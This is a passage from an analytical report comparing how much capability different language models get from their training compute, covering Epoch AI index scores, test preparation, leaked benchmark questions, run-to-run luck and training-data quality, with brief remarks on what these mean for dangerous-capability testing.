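| DeepSeek-R1, May version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.0 (140.0 to 143.4) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 144.8 (142.7 to 147.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.7 (135.9 to 143.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September 2025 | 4.2 | 145.0 (142.5 to 146.8) |
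| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 | 141.3 (136.6 to 143.1) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146.1 (143.6 to 147.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 (144.8 to 147.7) |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 | 143.9 (141.6 to 145.7) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 (146.7 to 149.4) |

The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 is 7.5 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so this is a little over six months of progress. It is also close to the average 8-point gap that Epoch AI found between the best open and best closed models in the first months of 2026.

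Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that relation held here, the top model in the table could handle tasks nearly three times as long as the bottom one.

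The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 overlapped in the May 2026 version of the index but not in the September data, so the difference between these two models, at opposite ends of the table, is probably real. Many of the models in between still cannot be ranked with confidence. Individual values also shift when Epoch AI refits the index. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier table, almost two points lower than in September.

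In the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of 7 to 14 points, so a gap of 7.5 points is worth about 3 to 12 times the compute. Part of that gap reflects improvement over time, since Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after gpt-oss-120b. It also used slightly more compute. A straight line fitted to the nine models rises by about 8 points a year, and the models span only 5 points relative to that line, which is worth 2 to 5 times the compute. With nine models and intervals several points wide, much of the remaining spread could be noise.

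### How much the choice of models matters

Small changes to which models the table includes make the spread much wider. Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. The direct version scores 139.0, almost six points below the reasoning version and lower than any model in the table.

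Starting the comparison in April 2025 instead of May adds Llama 4 Scout, which Meta trained with 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and which scores 130.5. The May version of DeepSeek-R1, released less than eight weeks later and trained with nearly the same compute, scores 11.5 points higher, a difference equivalent to 7 to 43 times the compute. Some of that gap comes from reasoning, which Llama 4 Scout was not built to do. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it also answers directly. It scores 137.1 with somewhat less compute, making it about 4 to 11 times as efficient as Llama 4 Scout.

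Meta was a major developer with far more compute available than DeepSeek, so Llama 4 Scout would belong in any list of models from leading companies. A list of leading models would leave it out only because it performed badly.

The same kind of selection affects the whole index. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that it prioritises testing models near the frontier and covers smaller models less consistently. Disappointing models attract fewer testers and may never get the four results the index requires, so a comparison based on it probably understates how badly a training run can turn out.

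This selection is less of a problem for a warning than it sounds, because the dangerous surprise is a model that does much better than its compute suggests, and successful models are the ones that get tested. But selection does change the average. Most models in the table are well above the average of all published models for their compute, while the best of them is only a few points ahead of the others. The strongest models will therefore exceed a forecast by less if it starts from the average of leading developers than if it starts from the average of everything on a public leaderboard.

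### Nearly equal scores from very different compute

Comparisons at equal scores suggest that leading developers differ more in how much capability they get from their compute than the narrow range in the table implies.

DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5), GPT-5 (150.0) and Grok 4 (146.9) score within four points of each other. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 4.2 × 10²⁴, 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, a range of about 120 times. It marks the last two estimates as speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had the benefit of coming out four to five months after the others.

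Release dates can't account for much of this, because some similar pairs came out at almost the same time. Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking were released 16 days apart in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute, but it scores two points higher, and their intervals overlap. Even if that speculative estimate were 31 times too high, its full margin of error, Grok 4 would still have used more than three times Qwen's compute.

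GPT-4.5 provides firmer evidence, since Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as "likely" rather than "speculative". OpenAI released it in February 2025, less than four weeks before the March version of DeepSeek-V3. Neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, and the DeepSeek model scores 137.1 but used about 115 times less compute.

The same company's original DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, can be compared with Llama 3, and the compute used for both is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time, built with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. In the September data, V3 scores 133.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, which is five months older, scores 129.0.

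At 7 to 14 points per tenfold increase, 115 times the compute should have added 14 to 29 points, but GPT-4.5 gained only half a point. Its recipe may have been much less efficient than DeepSeek's. Alternatively, the slope from the Llama models may be too steep for runs of this size, because extra compute adds fewer points near the top. The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, since its slope for larger models is only about half as steep as its slope for major developers overall.

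The two explanations have different implications for safety. If GPT-4.5 had an inefficient recipe, a developer who applied DeepSeek's methods at GPT-4.5's scale could have produced a far more capable model, and past results at that scale would be falsely reassuring. If the slope is flatter at the top, those methods could not have produced such a large gain. But a gap of a few points between two models would then represent a very large multiple of compute, and the 3-to-12-fold figure for the nine models in the table would be too low.

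Optimising for benchmarks could also contribute. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones, which would make DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models look closer to the closed models than they are. The effect would have to be large to explain a hundredfold difference in compute.

### The same compute two years apart

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the September data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.8. The extra compute should account for only 1 to 3 points of the 15.6-point gap. Most of the rest is the upward drift in scores over time, about 7 points a year, part of which comes from the arrival of reasoning models.

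This is more than the full range among the nine models in the table. Drift is also noticeable over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)*, Moonshot's first K2 model ranked 10th of the 126 models in the index on its release day. It now ranks 123rd of 247.

Scores can differ by about four points even between two versions of one model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the version that OpenAI released three months later scores 121.9, although Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. The scores' intervals overlap, so the decline may not be real.

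### Models released in 2026

Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for most 2026 models. Two exceptions are Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026 after training it with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.2, one point above Kimi K2.5, with about 1.7 times the compute and three more months of progress in methods. Either difference alone would predict a larger lead, though the two scores' intervals overlap enough that the true lead might be larger.

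In August DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro, which scores 155.2. It gained 6 points in less than four months, almost the gap between the top and bottom of the nine-model table. The September data include no compute figures, so it isn't certain how much additional training the new version received. If DeepSeek kept the base model from April, as the name suggests, later training alone produced a gain equal to most of a year's drift at fixed compute, and a compute figure recorded in April would not reflect it.

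The spread among the most capable models is still unknown. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest systems in the spring of 2026, with index values between 154 and 159 in the September data. The table lists no compute for any of the three, so their compute could be similar or could differ by a factor of a hundred, as it did between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

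## How much of the spread is measurement error, test preparation or chance?

A model can look efficient because someone underestimated its compute, because its developer trained it on questions like those in the test, or because a training run happened to go well. Test preparation probably has the largest effect. When researchers gave 56 base models the same preparation, nearly all of the newer models' apparent advantage disappeared. Chance usually has little effect on a model's overall score, but it can affect whether a small model acquires a particular skill.

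### The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3

According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at any moment. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues list its training compute as 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. The usual formula gives two results, depending on which parameters it includes:

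6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁵·⁸

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²⁴·⁵

The first result matches their figure, so they almost certainly used the total parameter count. The second result is the better estimate for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, so their figure is about 18 times too high.

The hardware used provides an independent check on the study's compute figure. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *artemium's shortform* starts from 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, each with a top speed of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, they did about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at full speed, they would have done 1.4 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the study's figure.

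Correcting the figure makes V3's estimated efficiency 18 times as high, since it gets the same score from an eighteenth of the compute. DeepSeek's company-wide factor of 2.3 would change less, because it averages over all the company's models in the sample. Mertens and colleagues included DeepSeek under a rule requiring more than three models, so V3 counts for at most a quarter of that average. With the rest of the regression held fixed, correcting V3 alone would raise DeepSeek's factor to at most 4.7, about the same as Meta's 4.8. The change would be larger if they also used total parameters for other DeepSeek models, which seems likely because their formula doesn't distinguish active parameters from the rest. The Interconnects newsletter essay *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models", which fits the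 corrected figure much better than the original.

The error also undermines the study's rerun on the 793 models without LifeArchitect.ai estimates, where DeepSeek-V3 is the top model. The best score rises from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 73.2% for V3, or 1.8 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 of this to compute and 0.7 to shared progress in methods, with negative contributions from the developer and the individual model. If V3's compute were calculated from its active parameters and the slope stayed the same, compute would contribute only about 0.5, less than shared progress. A full refit would change the other terms too. The published breakdown is also inconsistent, since its parts add up to 1.2 but its stated total is 2.5. The rerun is therefore poor evidence that compute dominates at the frontier.

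### Guesses about closed models

Most open models have published parameter and token counts, so their compute figures are usually close to the true values. For closed models, Epoch AI sometimes has to guess the number format used and even the type of chip, which it guesses from the developer and the year.

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the margins of error on its compute estimates now represent 90% intervals. The speculative estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 have the widest margin, 31x, and Grok 4's estimate is 7.6 times GPT-5's. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.06 to almost 1,000, so it isn't certain which model used more compute.

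A rough calculation shows how much such errors could widen the 41-fold gap, assuming that both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If every compute figure had Epoch AI's smallest margin of error, a factor of three, removing the errors would narrow the gap to about 27-fold. This probably overstates the problem for a sample made up mostly of open models. Speculative estimates for closed models have much larger errors, which could produce an apparent gap of about 200-fold among models that were all equally efficient.

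### Practice at the kind of question in the test

Developers often know which tests will be used on their models. They can add questions and answers to the main training text, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and don't regard it as cheating. It doesn't involve the actual test questions, but it makes scores hard to compare because some models get much more of this training than others.

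Researchers tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 did much better than older ones. The researchers then tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them all again. The tuning took very little compute compared with the models' original training.

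| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead at equal compute, before tuning | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same lead after tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Variation in scores explained, before tuning | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Variation in scores explained, after tuning | 98.9% | 95.8% |

More than 90% of the lead disappeared on both tests. The last two rows come from a regression on compute and whether a model was new or old. After tuning, the model's age made almost no difference, so compute alone explained nearly everything.

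Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results from untuned models are evidence that tuning didn't hide a real difference by bringing every model up to the same ceiling. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer text each model gave the highest probability, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, newer models had almost no lead in the usual format but led by 11 to 12 points when the questions were put in MMLU's format. Newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

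The researchers also created such a lead on purpose. They tuned a group of older models on the practice material, which put those models 8.6 points ahead of untuned copies on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. When they tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

The close fit after tuning allows a rough estimate of the remaining spread. If the 56 models were spread evenly over their range of compute, which is about four orders of magnitude, the unexplained variation would amount to about a 2-fold gap in compute between the 90th and 10th percentiles on MMLU, and about a 4-fold gap on GSM8K. Both are far below 41-fold, but test preparation can't explain the whole difference. The two sets of models also differ: the 56 are general-purpose base models, while most of the 809 in the larger study are adaptations, some of them specialised.

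Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on five more benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Some of the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared progress in methods may therefore come from better test preparation.

Test preparation matters for safety as well as for comparing models. Without practice, older models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored no better than chance on MMLU. After practice on 64,000 examples, the older models began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute. The smaller models already had some of the relevant knowledge, but the standard test didn't detect it. If a dangerous skill behaves the same way, a model that fails a test for it might pass after a little tuning.

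### Equal preparation through reinforcement learning

Results from this kind of tuning depend on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

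They replaced the practice set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts the other questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, so the method needs no other correct answers. With this method, the choice of first question changed the result by less than one point.

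Wang and Heckel gave the same test preparation to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After the preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions.

All these versions share a base model, so a regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues would count the gaps between their scores as differences in efficiency. At the MMLU-Pro slope, a 27-point gap near the middle of a test's range would correspond to about a 25-fold difference in compute. Differences in test preparation alone could therefore produce a gap close to the 41-fold one, at least in mathematics.

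Not every gap closed, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's output, stayed ahead. The method is also a form of post-training, so it may have improved the base model's reasoning as well as making it familiar with the task.

### Leaked test questions

A developer can also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four recent base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer, and none of this was in its input.

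Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and less than 1%. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models, but lowered DeepSeek's by only 1.5 points.

Marking every leaked question wrong is harsh, because a model might have solved some of them anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K problems it didn't reproduce, compared with 91% of the whole test. ERNIE may be good at such problems, or it may have been trained on these too without reproducing them. The leak is certain, but it could have raised ERNIE's average by much less than 17 points.

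Leakage probably explains little of the 41-fold gap. The estimate of that gap uses MMLU-Pro. In a leakage check of four models, ERNIE reproduced 0.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions and the other three reproduced none. But the models behind the 41-fold estimate are older, and nobody has run this check on them.

Small changes to a test can also reveal whether models were prepared for it. Researchers ran two finished models on 89 programming tasks and then on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both lost a similar amount, so the gap between them narrowed only from 8.0 points to 5.5. Preparation widens the spread only when some developers do more of it than others, because equal preparation raises every score by about the same amount.

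### Public and private tests

Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because developers can't see the questions. In 2026 the best open models were about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This suggests that developers of open models prepare more for public benchmarks, or gain more from doing so.

At the frontier's recent pace, the extra four months represent nearly 5 ECI points, equivalent to roughly 2 to 5 times the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores almost as high as Grok 4 with about 120 times less estimated compute, and correcting by the full factor of 5 would still leave a 24-fold difference.

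That correction may be too large. The private tests cover different skills from the public ones, and testers often run open models through outside providers whose technical faults can lower scores. The ECI also includes some private tests, so it already reflects part of the difference.

### Luck on the test

Models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it is run on a test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on the two smallest tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 questions. A lucky run that raised a score from 30% to 40% would look like the effect of 3.6 times the compute, at the MMLU-Pro slope.

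Averaging over repeated runs removes most of this noise, but a small test can still happen to contain questions that suit one model. Madaan and colleagues estimated that the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions was 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100 questions, and 0.7 points on the much larger MMLU. On large tests, this error is far smaller than the gaps between released models.

### Luck in training

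Chance differences between the ten repeated 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues can be expressed as a multiple of compute. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation between runs was 0.87 points. After correcting for guessing and using the MMLU-Pro slope to convert scores to compute, this is equivalent to a 1.7-fold difference in compute between runs at the 90th and 10th percentiles. On HumanEval, where scores were much lower, the equivalent difference was about 3.5-fold.

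Developers who can train a large model only once can still estimate this noise by comparing scores from the last few saved versions of that run. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, varying either the starting values or the order of the training text. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also tended to vary most between the last few saved versions of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 saved versions of one model spanned 1.7 points.

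Two of the fifty runs in *PolyPythias* were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and had sudden jumps in loss during training. The other runs had consistent scores but often gave different answers. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers. Two models with the same overall score can therefore succeed on quite different questions, which matters when assessing one specific ability.

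Other experiments found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most benchmarks differed greatly between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the starting values varied. Accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable.

Fine-tuning can add more random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from a test of 1,000 questions. For base models, Madaan and colleagues had found that variation between runs was generally well below the margin from the choice of questions. Most of the 809 models are adaptations, so figures from base models may understate how much chance contributes to the 41-fold gap.

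### Identical recipes on either side of a jump

Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and near that point a little luck can have a large effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to handle longer numbers and the rest mostly failing. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

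The researchers found the same pattern with MMLU. Repeated training from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the final layers to random values and continued training on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mix. When 10% of the mix was multiple-choice questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or higher. The jump from near zero to 25% mainly reflects learning the answer format, so it is weaker evidence about complex skills.

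Models split more sharply on a language task, turning statements into questions. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer models on examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the two rules gave different results, most models scored 100%, but some scored zero. In the MMLU experiment, training loss varied smoothly across the 80 runs and did not form separate clusters, so a developer who saw a normal training loss could not tell from it which MMLU cluster the model would fall into.

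Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such differences in the PolyPythias models. One of their tests was a simple prompt to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and at 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, but at different points in training.

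The skill appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to use, through components called attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. Larger models learned such patterns earlier and more reliably, so luck mattered less for any given skill.

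One training run can therefore acquire a skill that an identical run does not, at least in small models near the size where the skill first appears. A broad benchmark hides most of this variation because it averages over many skills, but a test for one dangerous ability would show it. If a new model fails such a test, a second run of the same recipe might still pass.

### The difference that remains

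Errors in the compute figures and luck in training cannot account for most of the 41-fold gap. Even if every compute figure had a threefold margin of error and luck mattered as much as it did on HumanEval, removing both effects would leave a gap of about 21-fold, assuming the two are independent of real differences between models.

Correcting for unequal test preparation could shrink the spread further, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring it would require giving the models behind the 41-fold estimate the same preparation and repeating the regression. The 2- to 4-fold gaps among the 56 base models suggest that the remaining spread could be small for general-purpose models before post-training. These gaps are weak evidence about finished models, which also differ in specialisation and in how long they reason before answering.

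Some differences between individual models are too large to dismiss. Even if test preparation explained DeepSeek-V3's entire lead over Llama 3.1 405B, V3 would still have matched the older model with less than a tenth of the compute.

There is no reliable figure for the real spread among the most capable closed models, because their compute is too uncertain. There is also no measurement of how much chance affects results at that scale. The repeated training runs described here only go up to 7 billion parameters, and the clearest cases of a skill appearing in one run but not another come from much smaller models.

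## How much comes from training data?

Training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. In small experiments with compute held fixed, replacing public text from 2019 with public text from 2025 improved models about as much as using 12 times the compute. Training on a stronger model's answers can save far more compute than that on a narrow skill. It is unclear how much of this carries over to the most capable models, because their developers rarely publish what they train on.

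Training uses as much compute on a token of spam as on a token from a textbook. Developers can train a more capable model with the same compute by filtering out poor text, by changing the proportions of web pages, code, books and other sources, by adding model-written (synthetic) text, or by training on a stronger model's answers.

### Changing only the text

To isolate the effect of data, researchers keep the architecture and compute fixed and change only the training text. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, gave participants a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. Participants competed on how they cleaned and filtered the pool. The organisers found that the key step was using a model to judge which pages to keep. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen this way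 reached 64% on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens, using 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The largest models had about a billion parameters and each took 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Some corpora were separate collections, and others were versions of the same web text with stricter or looser filtering. Even at the largest size, scores from repeated runs on one corpus could have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a small gap between two corpora may be due to chance. Comparing models of 150 million parameters, which took about 2% as much compute, correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at the largest size about 80% of the time. Developers can therefore search for good text with little compute, but they will sometimes pick the worse corpus.

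*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) used one recipe to train models on nine corpora at four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It also included models trained on C4, an older web corpus, as a check. The table compares C4 with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The last column shows the scores corrected for guessing and converted with the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.789.

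| Test | C4 | FineWeb-Edu | Compute factor for FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 34% | 48% | about 31 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 67% | 77% | about 5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 68% | 67% | about 0.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 26% | 26% | none measurable |

Educational pages helped a lot with science questions but not with everyday situations, so a corpus's compute factor depends on what is tested. The 31-fold figure is also sensitive to the correction for guessing, because a score of 34% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Without the correction, the figure would be about 5.5-fold.

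Across 11 tests, the C4 model averaged 54.8% and the FineWeb-Edu model 56.7%. Hugging Face had already trained models of the same size on these two corpora with its own recipe and 17% more compute, and they averaged 50.6% and 54.1%. Switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu therefore raised the average by 1.9 points with the newer recipe and 3.5 with Hugging Face's. Switching from Hugging Face's recipe to the newer one raised it by 4.2 points on C4 and 2.6 on FineWeb-Edu, so the choice between these two corpora mattered no more than the other differences in training.

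Other pairs differ by more. The strongest of the nine corpora was Nemotron-CC-HQ. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion of its tokens matched the published model SmolLM2-1.7B with about one-eleventh of the compute. That comparison isn't controlled, since the two models also differ in their training procedure.

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in what they are good at. At the largest size, a model trained on MixtureVitae, a corpus with a lot of mathematics, code and worked instructions, had nearly the same average as one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But the MixtureVitae model scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while the FineWeb-Edu model scored 26% and 21%. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 64% and the MixtureVitae model 59%. Nezhurina and colleagues think that MMLU at this size partly measures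 whether the corpus contained material that looks like instructions, which is the test preparation described in the previous section.

### Public text from 2019 to 2025

The most recent experiment of this kind, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, appeared in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. It represents each year from 2019 to 2025 with a published model recipe and a public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection with much more sophisticated filtering.

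They trained combinations of these recipes and corpora with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated each compute factor from the least compute with which a newer corpus or recipe matched the older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in corpus was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and the change in recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

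If the two gains were independent, upgrading both would be worth about 44 times the compute. But the researchers estimate a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, barely more than the gain from text alone. They still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for the recipe and the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Those scores come from one run per combination, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

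Newer training text was not always better. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests are in ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's variety probably didn't help. On a programming test, the models trained on the Pile might have done better than those trained on OpenWebText.

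These factors measure change over time, but they also indicate roughly how far apart two developers could be at one moment. A developer still using 2019-quality text in 2025 would need roughly 12 times as much compute to match one using the best public corpus, at least for small models. Leading developers all filter their text, so the differences among them due to text quality are probably smaller.

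### Whether the gains last in larger runs

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. According to the 2019-to-2025 comparison, filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which tends to work worse than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality.

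*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acceleration, which means reaching the same performance with less data, from advancement, which means reaching a better final performance. Acceleration is valuable in a short training run, but the benefit fades as the run gets longer. The paper proves that when the training text already has the same make-up as the target (the material the model will be tested on), selecting or reweighting that text cannot improve the final result. Advancement is possible only when the training text differs from the target in a way that better selection can reduce.

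One experiment in the study had almost no mismatch. It trained models on seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and code, and weighted each source equally in the final measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Using equal amounts of each source gave an average perplexity of 19.71, with an error of 0.17. Five methods for finding a better mix gave between 19.66 and 20.17. One of them, DoGE, lowered perplexity on C4 from 49.67 to 42.42 but raised it on computer code from 5.16 to 6.70, so it mostly traded better prediction of some text for worse prediction of other text. The models in the study had at most 1.1 billion parameters, so the pattern still needs testing in larger models.

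Ordinary web pages are a poor match for exam questions, which may be why the gaps between corpora in Nezhurina and colleagues' experiment grew wider in larger models. Much the same is probably true of specialised dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software. Few web pages cover these skills, so a developer who collected relevant text could keep an advantage even in a very large training run.

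Selecting text for a particular target has produced moderate gains so far. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method that chooses text based on which neurons the text activates in an existing model. On average across six benchmarks, the methods it was compared with needed 1.27 to 2.42 times as much compute to reach the same performance. The largest difference from random selection was 3.7-fold, on a test of story endings.

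### What data composition adds to predictions

Controlled experiments show what data can do, but not how much it contributes to the differences between released models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied this in 92 published base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, architecture and mix of data sources. Many developers publish little about their training data, so the team also had each model write thousands of passages without a prompt and sorted them by type. Where the true mix was known, the share of web-like passages closely tracked the share of web text in the training data (a correlation of 0.92).

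They then trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores and tested it on language models left out of its training data. Using data composition and design choices as inputs, in addition to model size and number of training tokens, reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The biggest improvement was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the error fell from 9.5 points to 6.9. It fell from 8.1 to 6.9 on HumanEval and from 4.0 to 3.5 on MMLU.

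Most of the error therefore remained. This could mean that data matters less than the controlled experiments suggest, but it could also reflect how coarse the data categories were. Carefully and carelessly filtered web corpora both count as "web", although much of the skill in preparing data lies in the filtering. The 3% to 28% reduction probably reflects the value of knowing the broad recipe rather than data's full contribution. Architecture also accounts for some of the reduction, though Liu and colleagues found that architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects.

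For a model scoring near 50% on MMLU, an error of 4 points corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute, after correcting for guessing and using the MMLU-Pro slope. That fits the narrow spread among base models in the previous section better than the 41-fold gap. But weak models lower the average error, because they score about 25% on MMLU whatever they were trained on.

The share of code in the training data had one of the clearest effects. Models trained on more than 20 to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on tests of everyday language, and 15 to 25% seemed the best compromise. The data came from what developers chose to release, so other differences between developers could explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different amounts of code, and the results largely agreed.

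### Synthetic text and the compute behind it

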